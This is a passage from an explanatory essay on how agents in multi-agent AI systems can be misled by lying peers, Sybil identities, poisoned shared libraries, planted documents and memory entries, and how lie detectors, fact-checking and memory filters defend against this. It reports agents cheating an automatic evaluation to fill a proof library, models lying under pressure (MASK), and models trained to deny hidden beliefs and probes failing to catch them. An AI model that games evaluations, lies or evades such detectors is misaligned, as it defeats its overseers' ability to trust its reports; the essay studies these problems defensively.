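Yu and colleagues also compared several remedies. Acceptance of the false claim was 84.4% with no remedy and 79.7% when they reminded agents to think independently and judge the evidence. Labelling the original background pages as official made almost no difference. Adding articles that refuted the claim lowered acceptance to 57.1%, and sending a correction to every honest agent lowered it to 27.8%. The last two worked best, but they require someone who already knows the claim is false.

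### Does it matter who talks to whom?

Yu and colleagues connected their agents in three ways: everyone to everyone, as a branching tree, and as two communities. Most models ended up accepting about the same share of claims in all three. One likely reason is that all the agents searched the same web, so an agent could find a claim without getting it from its neighbours. Claude Opus 5 was an exception, accepting 47% of claims when everyone was connected and 34% in the two communities.

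Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, found that the network had little effect even without a shared web. He measured how eight small models changed their confidence in a claim after hearing from a peer, then simulated 10,000 agents that followed the measured rules. In classical theories of group opinion, agents average their neighbours' views, so the group's average stays where it began. The language models drifted instead. If each step shifts the group's average confidence m by a small positive amount b, then after T steps:

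$$m(T) = \min\{1,\ m(0) + Tb\}$$

If a group's confidence in a claim starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.01 per step, the group is certain after 80 steps, even if the claim is false and nobody has lied. Populations based on four of the eight models became confident of false claims, regardless of the network. None of the models had more than 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) found that a network's structure strongly affected how easily a minority could change a convention. Each simulated agent tried only to choose the same word as its partner, using rules of choice taken from four language models. The team started with 10,000 agents that had settled on one word, and made some of them insist on another. In a network where a few agents had many more connections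 than the rest, a median of 3% was enough to convert the population if the insistent agents held the best-connected positions. It took 16% in random positions and 35% in the least connected ones.

These percentages don't carry over to facts, because a word becomes the right one once everyone uses it, while a claim about a pit can be false even if everyone repeats it. They do suggest that where agents mostly copy their neighbours, an attacker would do best to target the best-connected agent first. Networks are also hard to compare because, as *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) points out, adding links usually adds messages. A dense network may spread more errors just because its agents send more messages.

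### A library that everyone uses

A common store can spread bad content to a whole group at once. For example, 100 mathematical agents at Google DeepMind shared a library of accepted proofs. According to Clark, they correctly solved 37 of their 71 problems in about an hour. After one agent found a way to cheat the automatic evaluation, the group "solved" the other 34 in only 27 minutes.

Each worthless proof that entered the library falsely implied that its problem was solved. The problem then left the list of open ones, so honest agents lost the chance to work on it. Some agents also saw the cheats' proofs pass and concluded that the warning against cheating in their instructions was a bluff.

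Of the agents, 62% never noticed the cheating. Another 24% refused to take part and reported it, some on the public message board. They couldn't remove an entry or formally dispute it, and nobody was watching the channel for complaints. All 34 entries in the library relied on the same faulty evaluation, so together they gave an agent no more reason to believe them than that evaluation alone did.

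### What five reports are worth

Suppose B thinks a pit in [2,3] is as likely as not, and five agents report that there isn't one. Each agent is as reliable as Dog was earlier, saying "no pit" for 90% of clear squares and 30% of squares with a pit, so one report triples the odds that the square is clear. If the five looked separately and their errors are unrelated, the odds are:

$$1 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 243$$

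Now suppose the first agent looked and the other four copied its report. The copies would have arrived whether the first agent was right or wrong, so each one multiplies the odds by 1:

$$1 \times 3 \times 1 \times 1 \times 1 \times 1 = 3$$

The chance of a pit is 0.4% in the first case and 25% in the second. As before, B should enter only if the chance is below 1%, so if it mistakes the copies for separate observations, it will enter a square that has a 25% chance of killing it.

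Often B won't know whether the agents copied one another. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that all five are repeating one report and a 90% chance that they looked separately. The odds are then:

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.9^5 + 0.1 \times 0.9}{0.9 \times 0.3^5 + 0.1 \times 0.3} \approx 19$$

A slight suspicion of copying cuts the odds that the square is clear from 243:1 to 19:1, so the chance of a pit is now about 5%. More reports of the same kind can lower the odds further. If twenty agents all say "no pit", the odds fall below 7:1. Twenty agents with imperfect sensors would seldom all agree, even about a clear square, so copying becomes a likely explanation for their agreement.

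A claim can also come back to the agent that passed it on. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes how an unsupported claim enters other agents' contexts, where they may mistake it for supporting evidence, and gains credibility as it reappears. Suppose B hears T's lie, gives it the weight of one ordinary report, and repeats it to Crane. If B then counts each repetition from Crane as a new report, its odds that the lie is true triple each time, rising from 3 to 243 after four repetitions, even though only T has lied.

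B can avoid this by tracing each report to its original source, as the EB-MAS system of Li and colleagues does, and counting sources instead of mentions. But tracing works only if every agent passes on the name of the original source. It also won't reveal that five separate observers share a faulty sensor or run on models with the same blind spot.

### One operator with many names

If T can pose as several agents, it doesn't need others to repeat its lie. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) named this tactic. Many systems guard against a bad participant by giving the same job to several participants, but one participant using several names can defeat this. Signatures don't help, just as they don't help against a liar that changes its name, because T can create a key for each name.

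B would need to know whether two names belong to two different agents. Douceur argues that without an authority to vouch for this, the only direct proof is a task that one agent couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a time limit. Even then, if T has ρ times the resources of the weakest agent B will accept, it can pass as ρ agents. B also has to test everybody at the same time, or T can take the tests one after another under as many names as it likes.

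Asking accepted agents to vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem. If B admits any newcomer that q accepted agents vouch for, T needs to get only q names accepted. Those names can then vouch for any number of others. Douceur concludes that a large system can't rule out the attack unless some authority, explicit or hidden in the system's design, ties each name to a separate participant.

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million accounts about two weeks after its launch. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz found exposed data on the site suggesting that only 17,000 people were behind the accounts, an average of about 88 each. Wiz could also access roughly 1.5 million login tokens, any of which would have let an outsider post as the agent it belonged to. An attacker could therefore have posted as existing agents with good reputations,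 as well as creating new ones. Moltbook has since fixed the leak.

An agent that saw 80 accounts agree on Moltbook couldn't tell whether one person or 80 people were behind them. Tran warns that operators could manufacture a consensus but doesn't describe a case in which one did, and running many agents isn't an attack in itself.

### How honest agents can agree despite liars

Dishonest agents can also divide a group by telling its members different things. Suppose B and Crane must cross [2,3] together or not at all, and Dog tells each of them whether it is safe. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease studied this difficulty as a story about generals who must all attack or all retreat, although some of them may be traitors. Applied to the cave, their two requirements are:

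1. All honest receivers act on the same message.
2. If the sender is honest, they act on the message it sent.

No procedure can guarantee both requirements with three agents, one of them a traitor, if a receiver can misreport what the sender told it. Suppose Dog tells B "safe", and Crane tells B that Dog said "pit". B can't tell whether Crane is lying about Dog's message or Dog told them different things. Because Dog may be honest, B has to follow "safe" to meet the second requirement. By the same reasoning, if Crane is honest and did hear "pit" from Dog, Crane has to follow "pit". So if Dog is the traitor and told them different things, B and Crane act differently, and the first requirement fails.

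A fourth agent, Fox, solves the problem. B, Crane and Fox tell one another what Dog said, and each follows the majority of the three versions. If Fox is the traitor and Dog honestly told everyone "pit", B and Crane each have at least two versions of "pit" and at most one of "safe", so they stay out. If Dog is the traitor and told B "pit" but the others "safe", all three have one "pit" and two "safe", so they all go in.

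In general, the group needs more than three times as many participants as traitors, so it needs four to cope with one traitor and seven to cope with two. The method assumes that messages arrive unaltered, that each receiver knows who sent them, and that each identity belongs to a different participant. Douceur calculates that if a system can tolerate a share φ of bad identities and each attacker can acquire g identities, it can tolerate only a share φ/g of attackers. For example, if the limit is one third and each attacker has ten identities, the system can tolerate attackers as only one thirtieth of its participants.

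Signatures remove the need for a large honest majority. Crane can now show B the message that Dog signed, but can't invent a different one. If Dog signed both "safe" and "pit", the honest agents can compare the two, see that Dog is the traitor, and follow a rule they chose in advance, such as staying out. Lamport and colleagues show that if nobody can forge messages, the problem can be solved for any number of participants and traitors.

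With or without signatures, these procedures give the honest agents the same message, but that message may be false. In the example with Fox, a traitorous Dog led three honest agents to agree on "safe", and they would have walked into a pit. Dog could have done this more simply by sending everyone the same signed lie. Both requirements would then hold, and the agents would see no sign of the lie.

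Lamport and colleagues also wanted to prevent a few traitors from making the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, and suggested that the generals vote. They reasoned that traitors could change the result only if the loyal generals were almost evenly divided, in which case neither plan could be called bad. That is reasonable for a choice between plans, but not for a question of fact. If honest agents are evenly divided about whether a square has a pit, half of them are wrong, and a single traitor's vote can decide whether the group falls in.

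### When the odd one out is right

A majority can also be wrong when only one agent has seen the evidence. Suppose T writes in a shared library that [2,3] is clear. Four agents read this and tell B there is no pit there. Dog, the only one that has examined the square, tells B there is one. If B goes by majority vote, it will wrongly conclude, four to one, that the square is clear.

Dog is probably right. Even if B gives the note as much credit as one honest observation, the note only raises the odds that the square is clear from 1 to 3. Dog reports a pit for 10% of clear squares and 70% of squares with a pit, so its warning divides those odds by 7. That leaves odds of 3/7 that the square is clear, or a 70% chance of a pit. If B counted the four agents as separate witnesses, it would triple the odds four times, get 81/7, and think the square 92% likely to be clear.

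*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) compared voting and discussion in groups of three language-model agents. None of the agents meant to deceive, but some had read a false passage that supported a wrong answer. The agents either answered separately, with the majority answer winning, or discussed the question first.

When one of the three agents was misinformed, discussion never did significantly better than a simple vote. On moral judgements, accuracy was 7 to 12 percentage points lower after discussion, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded the others instead of being outvoted. When two or all three were misinformed, discussion was usually better, by as much as 24 points. The misinformed agents had all read the same passage, so a simple vote counted the same falsehood two or three times.

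Discussion also let a single well-informed agent help the rest. On commonsense questions, giving one agent a true passage produced 48% to 81% of the improvement from giving it to all three. Giving one agent a false passage caused only 25% to 28% of the harm from giving it to all three. This difference between true and false passages was smaller on factual questions, and with one model it disappeared.

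Becker and colleagues also warned the agents, in one sentence, that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning raised accuracy by up to 18 points in groups that discussed the question and then voted. It did no measurable harm when the passage was true. Adding an agent to list unsupported claims just before the vote never helped.

A group that ignores lone dissenters is safer from a lone liar but will also ignore Dog. It could do better by asking each agent how it knows. Four would say they had read the note, and Dog would say it had examined the square. This exposes copying among honest agents, but T could also claim to have examined the square.

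## Can the receiver check that the speaker believes what it says?

T can lie about how it knows that [2,3] is clear, so B would do better to find out whether T believes the claim. A speaker is sincere if it believes what it says, even if what it says is false. Insincerity is easy to expose when someone else forged or altered the message, and much harder when the speaker itself is lying.

### Asking the agent named in the message

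Suppose Crane receives a message in Dog's name saying that [1,2], the square to the north, is safe. In fact it has a pit. Crane can go back to Dog and perform $\mathrm{ASK}(KB_{Dog},\ Safe_{1,2})$. The answer depends on how the false message arose:

| What happened | Dog's answer | Does Crane learn that something is wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| An impostor wrote in Dog's name | No | Yes |
| An intermediary removed the "not" from Dog's report | No | Yes |
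| Dog lied | Yes | No |
| Dog has a faulty sensor, or somebody deceived it | Yes | No |

A "no" means only that Dog's store doesn't imply that the square is safe. Dog may have no opinion, so Crane should also ask whether the square is dangerous.

The check works only if the attacker can't answer in Dog's place, which a digital signature on the reply would ensure. It also fails if the attacker can write to Dog's knowledge base, because the attacker can then plant the lie there first and Dog will honestly confirm it.

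A lying Dog can say yes because it composes its own replies. In the original design for direct sharing, ASK reads the other agent's store, so Crane would find what Dog really believes about the pit. But Dog's programmer could keep a second store, containing the lie, for visitors to read.

### What "tell" and "inform" promise

Designers of agent languages defined messages in terms of the speaker's state of mind. A KQML "tell" means only that the sentence is in the sender's "virtual knowledge base", not that it is true or that the receiver should believe it. *Specification of the KQML Agent-Communication Language* (Finin, Weber and colleagues, 1993) provides a separate message, "insert", for asking the receiver to store a sentence. The request can fail, for instance if the sentence contradicts the receiver's store or the sender has no authority to add it. The specification defines messages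 by what they imply about the sender because agents may have conflicting aims, and a receiver should be free to choose its response.

The word "virtual" makes the promise weaker than it looks, because an agent only has to appear to manage a knowledge base. If Dog says the square is safe and answers yes whenever anyone asks, it appears to have that sentence in its knowledge base, even if its sensors recorded something else.

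The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body, required belief outright. Under the standard from FIPA (2002), agent i may inform agent j of φ only if:

$$B_i\,\varphi \;\wedge\; \neg B_i\,(Bif_j\,\varphi \vee Uif_j\,\varphi)$$

The first part is the sincerity condition, that i believes φ. The rest is that i doesn't think j already has a view on φ, either a firm belief one way or the other ($Bif_j$) or a leaning ($Uif_j$). The sender wants j to believe φ ($B_j\,\varphi$), but the standard only entitles j to conclude that i believes φ. Whether j then comes to believe φ depends on j's trust in i's sincerity and reliability.

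This is more careful than the Edinburgh model, where whatever Dog says becomes knowledge. But j can justifiably draw that conclusion only if i follows the standard, and a liar doesn't. FIPA acknowledges in a footnote that an agent might have reasons to be insincere, such as protecting confidential information, but says the standard doesn't cover these cases.

### Can an outsider verify the promise?

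In 1998 Michael Wooldridge asked how anyone could establish that a program keeps such a promise. *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* (Wooldridge 1999) restates the problem as determining, from a program and the official meanings of a language's messages, whether the program respects those meanings whenever it communicates. Nobody understood how to attribute beliefs of FIPA's kind to programs, so the claim that a program sends φ only when it believes φ was not definite enough to prove.

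Wooldridge replaces belief with a kind of knowledge defined by the program's states. Write $g \sim_i g'$ if agent i's memory and its place in its program are the same in states g and g′ of the whole system. Then:

$$K_i\,\varphi \text{ holds in } g \iff \varphi \text{ holds in every } g' \text{ such that } g \sim_i g'$$

Suppose Dog is in [1,1] and its memory records no breeze. If its sensor never fails, [1,2] has no pit in any state where Dog has this memory, so Dog knows there is no pit. If the sensor sometimes misses a breeze, there is a state where Dog has the same memory and [1,2] has a pit, so Dog doesn't know.

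A program that informs others only of what it knows in this sense can't send a false report, because the actual state is one of the states in which φ must hold. A proof that Dog's program meets this condition would therefore rule out honest mistakes as well as lies. However, the proof requires Dog's program and an accurate model of its surroundings, including the sensor. Crane would also have to make sure that Dog was running the verified program. An outside agent that joins an open forum is unlikely to offer any of this.

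Munindar Singh, another computer scientist, objected in 1998 to basing a standard on private mental states. He argued that a standard is useless if nobody can tell which agent has broken it. To check whether an agent believes its own announcement that it is raining, an inspector could look for "raining" in a data structure called "beliefs", but most agents have no such structure, and two agents with identical entries may behave differently. Whether an agent complies then depends on how its designer documented the program.

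Singh proposed that agents make public commitments instead. A seller might commit to quoting every buyer the same price within a given period, and to honouring the quote if the buyer accepts in time. Anyone with a record of the messages can check whether the seller kept these commitments, and the designer doesn't have to reveal the agent's code.

In the cave, Dog could commit to giving every teammate the same report on a square. If it told Crane "safe" and B "pit", the two messages would prove that it had broken the commitment. But Dog could keep this commitment by telling everyone the same lie. It could also commit to reporting only what is true, but then Crane would have to find out about the pit some other way before it could show that Dog had broken that commitment.

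### Catching the speaker in a contradiction

B can look for contradictions more actively by questioning T, which has said there is no pit in [2,3]. B felt a breeze in [2,2], so it asks whether there is a pit in [3,2], and T says yes to account for the breeze. B then asks whether [3,1] is breezy. A pit in [3,2] would cause a breeze there, so if T says no, it has contradicted itself.

The contradiction proves that at least one of T's statements is false. It doesn't show which one, or that T lied, since T may have a faulty sensor or have changed its mind between answers.

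If T's answers are consistent, B learns even less. Statements are consistent if there is some possible cave in which they are all true. To lie consistently, T only has to keep a second knowledge base that describes a cave with the pit in [3,2] instead of [2,3], and answer every question from it. Questioning catches liars that improvise. It also makes a careful liar commit to more claims, some of which B may be able to test, such as the breeze in [3,1].

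### Language models under pressure

A language model has no list of beliefs to inspect, but a tester can compare what it says when it has a reason to lie with what it says when it has none. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, did this with 30 models and 1,500 hand-written examples. Each example concerns a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has three steps:

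1. A "pressure prompt" gives the model an incentive to assert something false, for instance in a press statement.
2. In separate prompts, the tester asks about the proposition neutrally three times. For yes-or-no propositions, two indirect questions check that the model's answers fit together.
3. Another language model works out what each answer asserts, and a program compares the results.

Ren and colleagues count a model's statement under pressure as a lie if it differs from the model's neutral answer. They record that the model has no belief on the matter, and don't count a lie, if its neutral answers conflict with one another.

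Ten well-known models, all now out of date, lied in between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of examples. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60), so a speaker that knew more wasn't necessarily more sincere. The automatic verdicts matched human labels in 86.4% of the 150 examples the team checked by hand.

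Crane could use the same method on a language-model Dog by asking about the square again in a new session, without revealing why. This might expose a model that lied because of pressure in one conversation, but a model whose operator had told it to repeat the lie in every conversation would give the same false answer to the neutral question. Under MASK's definitions, that model would count as honest but mistaken.

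### Reading the model's activations

Researchers have therefore tried to detect lies without relying on the model's answers. They use a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) and estimates whether a statement is a lie. A common measure of a probe's quality is the AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest statement. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

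In *Telling FIBS* (2026), the best falsehood probes scored 0.98 with the large model Kimi K3. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by tool-using agents scored 0.979. But when its alarm threshold was set so that 2% of neutral turns triggered it, this probe caught only 56.8% of the runs in which an agent had falsified something. At 1%, it caught 18.9%.

Suppose the same rates applied to single messages, and ten of a forum's 1,000 messages were lies. At the looser threshold, the probe would catch about six lies and raise about 20 false alarms. At the stricter one, it would catch two and raise ten false alarms. A forum could use such a probe to choose messages for closer inspection, but not to decide what agents should believe.

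The probe in *AgentDecept* also didn't read the speaker's activations. The agents ran on Gemini, and the researchers replayed the record of their actions through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations. A receiver could do this without access to the speaker, but would detect only lies that the record reveals. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), the detectors tested on an earlier benchmark often failed to generalize from one type of lie to another, particularly when nothing in the transcript revealed the lie. A false report of what Dog's sensor recorded would be this kind of lie.

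### What the probes are really detecting

A probe may learn to detect something that merely accompanied lying in its training examples. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested earlier probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist who thinks the Moon landing was staged. The paper counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant.

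With Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes did well at first, scoring between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer followed instructions to play a character and every true one followed ordinary instructions, so a probe could succeed by detecting which instructions the model had received. von Klinski and colleagues then placed both the true and the false answers after the same character instructions. One probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers "Did you lie?", dropped from 0.90 to 0.33 and now tended to rate the true answers as lies.

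Another test compared true answers that broke an instruction with false answers that followed it. For example, the model was told to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets, and the probes compared "(13)" with "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5, so they tended to rate the obedient falsehood as more honest. This is a worrying fault if the liar is an agent whose operator ordered it to lie. A new probe, trained partly on false answers that followed instructions, scored 0.976 in the role-play test and 1.0 in this one. The team expects there are other misleading cues it hasn't found.

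Probes also have trouble detecting lies that nobody requested. The detector in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly, but barely separated spontaneous lies from truthful answers. Few of the test's lies were spontaneous (122 of 2,928 for the larger of two models), so an overall score would barely reflect this failure.

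### Models trained to keep a secret

Testing a lie detector requires statements that the speaker disbelieves. Training a model to say something false doesn't guarantee this, because the model may come to believe the falsehood or repeat it automatically. The same problem applies to the altered agent that Ju and colleagues put into a group chat. If their edit changed what the model believed about Kenny Lofton, the agent was spreading the falsehood sincerely, and even a perfect lie detector would not have flagged it.

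Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to solve this by training 13 models to act on a hidden belief and deny it. One believed that the user was a woman. Asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it used feminine forms. Asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender, while its written reasoning stated that it knew and should deny it. (The translation exposes the lie because the question doesn't seem to be about gender. An indirect question of this sort can work where a direct one fails.)

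The team, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared four detectors. Two were probes, one used the speaker's answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions, and one was a language model that read the speaker's reasoning along with its answer. The table gives each detector's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest statements it passed. Guessing would score 0.5.

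| Detector | Lies told on instruction | Lies by the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Language model reading the reasoning | – | 0.82 |

The last detector had an advantage, because Cooney and colleagues had verified the hidden beliefs by reading the models' reasoning and discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. A researcher can't prove that a model believes the opposite of what it says without already having detected the lie somehow, so the tests can include only lies that are detectable in at least one setting. Cooney and colleagues see no easy way around this circularity. They conclude that current detectors might help auditors look for bad behaviour, but can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

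Nobody had trained these models to evade the detectors, as a determined third party might. Brito and Baquero's detector for malicious caches caught none of them when the attacker was allowed to take account of it. The receiver also needs access to the speaker's activations or private reasoning. A company that runs both agents can arrange this, but a stranger on a forum sends only its messages. If the receiver demanded its activations, the stranger could send some from an honest model instead.

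## Can the receiver check the claim itself?

B wouldn't have to judge T's honesty if it could find out for itself whether there is a pit in [2,3]. Evidence about the square protects B equally well against liars, impostors, altered messages and honest errors caused by a faulty sensor. But B has to find that evidence, use resources to get it, and make sure that T didn't plant it.

### The argument for fact-checking

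Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, argues that agents that read outside documents need fact-checking for their own security. The argument runs as follows:

1. An attacker can subvert an agent with false data alone. A website selling a £100 plane ticket could falsely promise to refund 90% of the price after three days, which would give an agent looking for the cheapest fare a good reason to buy.
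2. The agent can't just refuse to be persuaded, because its job is to find information and act on it.
3. The style of a statement doesn't reveal whether it is false. People who try to spot deception this way do no better than chance, and language models can imitate the style of reliable writing.
4. The agent therefore needs evidence from outside the statement, about both the claim and its source.

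Researchers already work on gathering such evidence under the name of automated fact-checking, and Schlichtkrull proposes that agents use their methods.

The first premise has real examples. Schlichtkrull describes fake eBay listings for a scarce graphics card that warned human readers away, so only automated buyers would fall for them. The third premise has exceptions, since the models that queried the code graph rejected a sanitiser with "hack" in its name. But it holds for careful forgeries, and it explains why detectors of injected instructions miss so many false facts. An agent therefore needs outside evidence, but that evidence may not always exist, and the agent may not use it well.

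### From claim to verdict in five steps

The agent first chooses which claims to check. The claim about the refund matters because the purchase depends on it, while the year the website was founded probably doesn't matter. Human fact-checkers make similar choices and often start with the most harmful claims.

The agent then looks for evidence. Databases of earlier fact-checks are useful because misleading claims often recur. Next, it evaluates the sources by checking who runs a website and who wrote the reviews that praise it. Automated fact-checking has traditionally left out this evaluation of sources.

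The agent uses this evidence to decide whether to believe the claim. It needs a rule for cases where it finds no evidence or the evidence conflicts. Finally, it tells the user what it decided and why, so the user has a chance to notice if the agent was fooled.

### What a fact-check and a warning can do

Schlichtkrull tested the decision step with 60 invented scenarios, ten each about charity, finance, healthcare, law, politics and useless products. In each, a model helping a user with a task had found a document with false or misleading content, such as an advertisement for an investment that supposedly earned 8–12% a month. The model had to decide, yes or no, whether to pass the information on. In some runs, the prompt also contained a sentence refuting the document, a warning about its source, or both.

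Without this help, the 19 models passed on between 61.7% and 98.3% of the documents. With both kinds of help, they passed on between 0% and 31.7%, and only one model exceeded 10%. The table gives the results for five of them:

| Model | No help | Fact-check | Source warning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 43.3% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
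| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Command R+ | 98.3% | 76.7% | 38.3% | 31.7% |

The warning alone worked better than the fact-check alone for every model. This may be because a warning casts doubt on everything the source has written, not just on particular claims as a fact-check does. But someone has to know the source to warn about it, and an attacker can publish under a new name.

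The experiment probably overstates how well fact-checking would protect a working agent. The models didn't have to find the fact-check or the warning, and both were always right. According to Schlichtkrull, the best automated fact-checkers of the time judged only 60–65% of real claims correctly. All the documents were attacks, so a model that refused everything would have got a perfect score. Newer models have also superseded all 19 models tested.

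### When the agent has to find the evidence

In later experiments, the agents did the searching themselves. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search many sources and then write a long report in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*. For each of 100 research tasks, they invented a false conclusion and generated documents to support it. No report adopted the false conclusion without these documents. When one of the documents was among the available sources, an average of 54.7% of reports adopted it, across two agent programs that each ran on three models.

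Zhu and colleagues had kept only documents that five models, including these three, all judged false after searching for evidence. So the three models could recognise the documents as false when checking was their whole task, but they often didn't check in the middle of a longer one. The agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when they met it before starting their research, and in 85.5% when they met it just before writing. Those that met it earlier could still find better information during their research.

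In *DRNOISE* (2026), the agent has to work out each answer from several records. One question asks which supplier had a current safety certificate and also delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No record names the supplier, but two separate sets of records lead to it. The experimenters added one document that named the wrong supplier outright. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 15.7%, and three other models that had done well without the false document lost 70 to 88 percentage points.

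GPT-5.4 always retrieved at least one true record along with the false document, but it stopped looking sooner, after an average of 4.5 searches instead of 7.1. The table shows how many of the 100 questions it answered correctly, in single runs with the false document present, when the experimenters changed its instructions or its evidence:

| Change | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| A general instruction to verify what it finds | 28 |
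| Instructions to check summaries against the underlying records | 64–67 |
| A true document that states the answer directly | 63 |
| All the relevant records supplied at once | 91 |

GPT-5.4 could therefore usually detect the lie once it had the records. The specific instructions worked well, but their author knew what form the attack would take.

An agent's own confidence is a poor guide to when it should check. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) put one false article at the top of the first search results in an invented internet with thousands of other articles available. GPT-5's accuracy dropped from 65.1% to 18.2%. The six models tested rarely searched further when sources disagreed, and they stayed highly confident in their wrong answers.

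### Screening a claim without outside evidence

Searching is slow, so some defences judge a claim only by its content, its source and what the agent already has in memory. One is AM-Sentry, the memory filter that Torres and colleagues proposed for office assistants. It screens information when the assistant saves it and again when the assistant retrieves it.

At the strictest level, a language model scores each possible memory on seven points:

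- whether it could change the agent's behaviour
- whether it affects sensitive information
- how trustworthy its source is
- whether it contradicts other memories
- whether it gives instructions
- whether anyone could verify it
- whether it has a clear future use

If the first score is too low, the program rejects the memory. Otherwise, it combines the other scores. A second model then looks for signs that the text manipulated the first model. When the assistant later retrieves a memory, another check removes it if it is irrelevant, contains instructions, contradicts trusted information, or makes unverifiable claims from an untrusted source.

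Without a defence, the assistants acted on the planted content about 60% of the time. With the strictest policy and the retrieval check, attacks succeeded less than 12% of the time on average with three of the four models, and 20% of the time with Llama 3.1 8B. Llama often misapplied the checklist and let 77% of the planted messages into memory, so most of its protection came from the retrieval check.

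To measure the loss of usefulness, Torres and colleagues gave the assistants questions and tasks about a simulated working week of 32 emails and calendar events, some of which changed earlier plans. They scored how closely the answers matched reference answers, from 0 to 1. For the memory design they report in most detail, the stricter settings generally lowered the score by 0.01 to 0.04. Llama's score fell more because the model also blocked legitimate memories, and ExpeL, a design that learns from records of past tasks, did worse as the policy became stricter.

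These losses are small, but a short simulated week may not contain many of the hard cases. The checklist scores can't distinguish a colleague's real change of address from a forged one, because AM-Sentry checks whether someone *could* verify a claim without verifying it. The attackers also didn't know about the defence and didn't try to get around it.

### When is a check worth its cost?

Suppose an agent that pays bills has read that a supplier changed its account number, and there is a 2% chance that this is false. Phoning the supplier on a number already on file would cost £5 in staff time and settle the question. Withholding payment would mean a £40 late fee. If p is the chance that the claim is false, H the harm of acting on it if it is, c the cost of the check and d the cost of not acting, the expected costs are:

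$$\text{pay now: } pH \qquad \text{phone first: } c + pd \qquad \text{withhold: } d$$

The middle formula includes $pd$ because the agent withholds payment if the call exposes a lie. For two invoices, this gives:

| Invoice | Pay now | Phone first | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | £2 | £5.80 | £40 |
| £10,000 | £200 | £5.80 | £40 |

The agent should pay the small invoice and phone about the large one, because the break-even point is £290. For the £10,000 invoice, phoning is worthwhile unless the chance of a lie is below about 0.05%, so an attacker would need an extremely good reputation to avoid the check.

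An attacker could instead steal small amounts. If the agent considers each £100 invoice separately, it will never phone. But 60 such invoices put £6,000 at risk, with an expected loss of £120, and one call would protect them all. The agent should therefore count every action that will depend on the claim when it decides whether to phone.

The call might also give the wrong answer. If it does so 10% of the time, a reassuring call reduces the chance of a lie from 2% to about 0.23%. For an invoice above roughly £17,700, that still leaves an expected loss of more than £40, so the agent should withhold payment whatever the supplier's staff say, and there is no point in phoning. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. As the harm from a mistake grows, an agent with an imperfect check may move from acting without a check,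 to checking, to declining without a check, because a check is useful only if it can change what the agent does.

Wang and colleagues built a program that chooses checks in this way. On simulated tool-using tasks, it spent 33.9% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information, and neither approved a harmful action. A policy of checking everything spent more and still approved some harmful actions. But these tests mostly used outdated memories, and an attacker can make a lie look more reliable than an old memory.

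### Keeping a claim apart until it matters

An agent often can't calculate H when a message arrives, because it doesn't yet know what it will do with the information. It can store the claim separately and check it only when an action depends on it.

If B does this with T's statement that [2,3] has no pit, it won't use the statement as a premise, so it won't infer the false pit in [3,2] either. When B wants to go north, it sees that the move depends on an unverified claim and first makes the detour to [3,1], where the lack of a breeze exposes the lie. (A breeze wouldn't have proved the claim true, since [2,3] and [3,2] could both have pits.)

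*Reliable Agent Memory through Fine-Grained Transactions* (Xiao, Bao and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's memory into accepted facts, pending claims, and a history of replaced facts and rejected claims. If the agent hears an unconfirmed report that a user called Mia has been promoted, it keeps her recorded job as the accepted fact and stores the promotion as pending. If it rejected the report instead, it would keep the same accepted fact but stop waiting for evidence about the promotion.

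Sorting claims correctly is difficult. Xiao and colleagues trained a small model to do it, and 25% of the records it wrote as accepted facts should not have been accepted. Five existing methods, adapted to the same model, got 28% to 34% wrong. A safer design would hold all outside claims by default, but the agent would then have more to check later.

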